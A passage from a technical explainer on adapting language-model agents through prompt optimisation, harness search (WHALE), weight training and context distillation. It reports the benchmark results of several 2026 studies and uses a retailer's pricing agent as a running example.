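Tiwari and colleagues also tested the final prompts and weights separately. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored 11.6% with the plain prompt, and the final prompt scored 10.6% with the original weights. The trained weights and final prompt together scored 21.2%. In mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the weights.

On CodeIO, the weights from Fast-Slow Training scored 43.1% with their optimised prompt and 25.1% without it, so an agent trained this way depends on its prompt. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% without an optimised prompt. The Fast-Slow Training weights had therefore learned much less of the task, which is probably one reason they stayed closer to the original model.

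The text is also harder to replace than is usually argued. When Tiwari and colleagues gave the HoVer-hard weights a prompt optimised for the original model, the score fell from 21.2% to 17.9%. The final prompts also don't fit well with the supposed split, in which text holds specific knowledge and weights hold general skill. The CodeIO prompt instructs the model to carry long calculations through and never to insert made-up numbers, which is general advice that the weights could hold just as well. These experiments show that text and weights can both contribute to adaptation, but not that they naturally split it this way.

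### WHALE: changing the harness as well

A prompt can't fix every problem outside the model. If the retailer's harness stops the agent after two calls, the agent can look at the prices and then submit a repair, but it can't test the repair first, whatever its prompt or weights. Kim and colleagues' method, WHALE, therefore alternates weight training with a search over the harness code, including its prompts.

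In the weight phase, the agent makes eight attempts at each training problem, and the software fine-tunes the model on the successful attempts. In the harness phase, Claude Opus 4.7 reads the earlier harnesses, their scores and the agent's logs, then writes three new harnesses. The software tests each one on 256 problems and keeps the best harness found so far. In the main experiments, each cycle included 0.6 passes over the training data and six rounds of harness search.

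| What changes | Search questions | Competition mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Weights only | 38.3% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| Prompts and weights | 35.3% | 17.9% | 25.7% |
| Harness and weights (WHALE) | 48.3% | 24.8% | 29.8% |

Kim and colleagues call the third row Fast-Slow Training, but it is a version of WHALE that can change only the prompts. It uses neither GEPA nor reinforcement learning across a population of prompts, so its scores are not a fair measure of the original Fast-Slow Training.

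Harness search matched weight training on the search questions because the starting harness was the main obstacle. The starting harness returned a single passage of at most 200 tokens and stopped after two turns. A better harness could rewrite the model's queries, return more passages and allow more turns. Harness search raised the share of attempts that retrieved a passage containing the answer from 26.9% to 60.6%. Weight training barely improved retrieval, but it made the model better at using what it found. When a retrieved passage contained the answer, the trained model answered correctly up to 79.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for harness search. WHALE gained from both better retrieval and better use of the retrieved passages. Harness search would probably have gained less if the starting harness had been less restrictive.

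In mathematics, the model usually ran out of tokens before it answered, and harness search alone helped little. Weight training taught the model to reason more briefly, because the successful attempts were those that finished within the token limit. After WHALE's first weight phase, harness search raised the share of responses with a boxed answer from 0.8% to 4.4%. Harness search alone had reached 0.6% with ten times as many rollouts.

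The search probably also needed some successes to guide it. If the agent solves 0.4% of problems, it will solve about one of the 256 used to test each harness, and which of three harnesses looks best will be largely a matter of luck. The differences between harnesses are easier to see once training has raised the success rate.

As with Fast-Slow Training, alternating worked better than doing each part once. When Kim and colleagues did all the weight training before the harness search, the system scored 43.0% on search questions and 15.6% on mathematics. They suggest that a long phase fits one part too closely to a version of the other that is about to change. Shorter weight phases, with 0.2 passes over the data and the same six rounds of search, raised WHALE's scores to 50.1% and 28.3%. But when they also cut the search to two rounds, the mathematics run became unstable and peaked at 16.7%,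 apparently because the search had accepted a harness that scored well by chance.

### Moving text into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave as it would with a text in its context, even when the text is absent. As in SDPO, a teacher receives the task x and some extra text c, and a student that receives only x learns to match the teacher's predictions. For the retailer, the teacher would have the playbook in its context, and the trained student would convert the prices without it.

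*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In the older, off-policy version, the teacher writes the attempts and the student learns to predict them. In the on-policy version, the student writes the attempts, which helps it learn to recover from its own mistakes. A teacher with the playbook will rarely write `price < 50` for electronics, so its attempts contain few examples of recovering from that error. The student will write it often, and the teacher's predictions at the next step show how to recover.

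*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same loss as SDPO, averaged over the tokens of each attempt. Its teacher reads a system prompt or a set of lessons that applies to every task, whereas SDPO's teacher reads feedback on one attempt.

To produce the lessons, a model worked through 30 problems and wrote down what it had learned, without seeing the correct answers. Ye and colleagues repeated this ten times, kept the lessons that worked best on validation problems and distilled them. They also distilled system prompts that another method had optimised. The table gives some of the results:

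| Text and task | Student | No text | Text in context | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons on mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Lessons on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Prompt for medical questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Prompt for detecting harmful content | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

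The distilled models did better than the original models given the text in context. Ye and colleagues point out that the students could also learn from additional problems they saw during training. In the experiments with lessons, the researchers also saved a checkpoint every two steps and reported the one with the best test score. The Sokoban test had only 128 games, so the 5.5-point lead over text in context could be partly luck, but the gain over the model without text is far too large for luck to explain.

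Distillation can also make one model's text useful to another. Lessons generated by Qwen3-8B lowered the scores of smaller Qwen3 models when included in their prompts. The smaller models' scores rose when they were instead trained by distillation from the larger model, which had the lessons in its prompt. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss in repeated rounds, each of which collects new lessons and then distills them.

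Distillation doesn't fully replace learning from reward, however. Tiwari and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning in Fast-Slow Training with distillation. On HoVer, the student outperformed the original model using the prompt, but levelled off well below Fast-Slow Training.

### What the retailer loses by distilling

Distillation removes the need to include the playbook in every call, but nobody can edit or withdraw the text once it is in the weights. After a migration, the retailer would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and distil a corrected playbook. At the settings Ye and colleagues used, distillation would take 50 training steps of 128 attempts each, or 6,400 attempts.

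Putting text back into the context may not work as expected either. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, gave distilled models the same text they had learned from, and accuracy clearly fell in eight of 14 settings. One Llama model answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without its old prompt and 65.3% with it. The prompt turned 15.7% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. This happens because ordinary distillation trains the model only without the text, so nothing keeps its behaviour with the text from getting worse.

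Their remedy adds a second loss for the student π_θ, with a weight of β:

β × KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | x, c) )

This trains the model to respond the same way when given the text as it already does without it. The share of correct answers that became wrong when the text was added fell in 12 of the 14 settings, and by 7.2 points on average across all 14. Each result comes from a single training run.

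The remedy trains the model to give the same answer with or without the playbook, so correcting the playbook might also have less effect on the model's answers. Wang and colleagues didn't test corrected text, but in one game where the text still helped after distillation, their remedy lowered the win rate with the text from 86.5% to 70.1%. The retailer would do better to distil only advice that is unlikely to change, such as checking a column's values before comparing prices, and to keep the prices' units in a note.

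### Closed models

All these methods train the agent's own weights, which rules out closed models unless the provider offers suitable tuning. BetterTogether's fine-tuning step could run on a service that accepts example attempts, but few closed models still have such a service. Closed models have, however, written text for open agents. GPT-5.2 wrote the prompt edits for Fast-Slow Training, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the harnesses for WHALE. If the retailer's agent has to run on a closed model, the nearest equivalent is to train a separate context writer, such as an advisor, and give its advice to the closed model.
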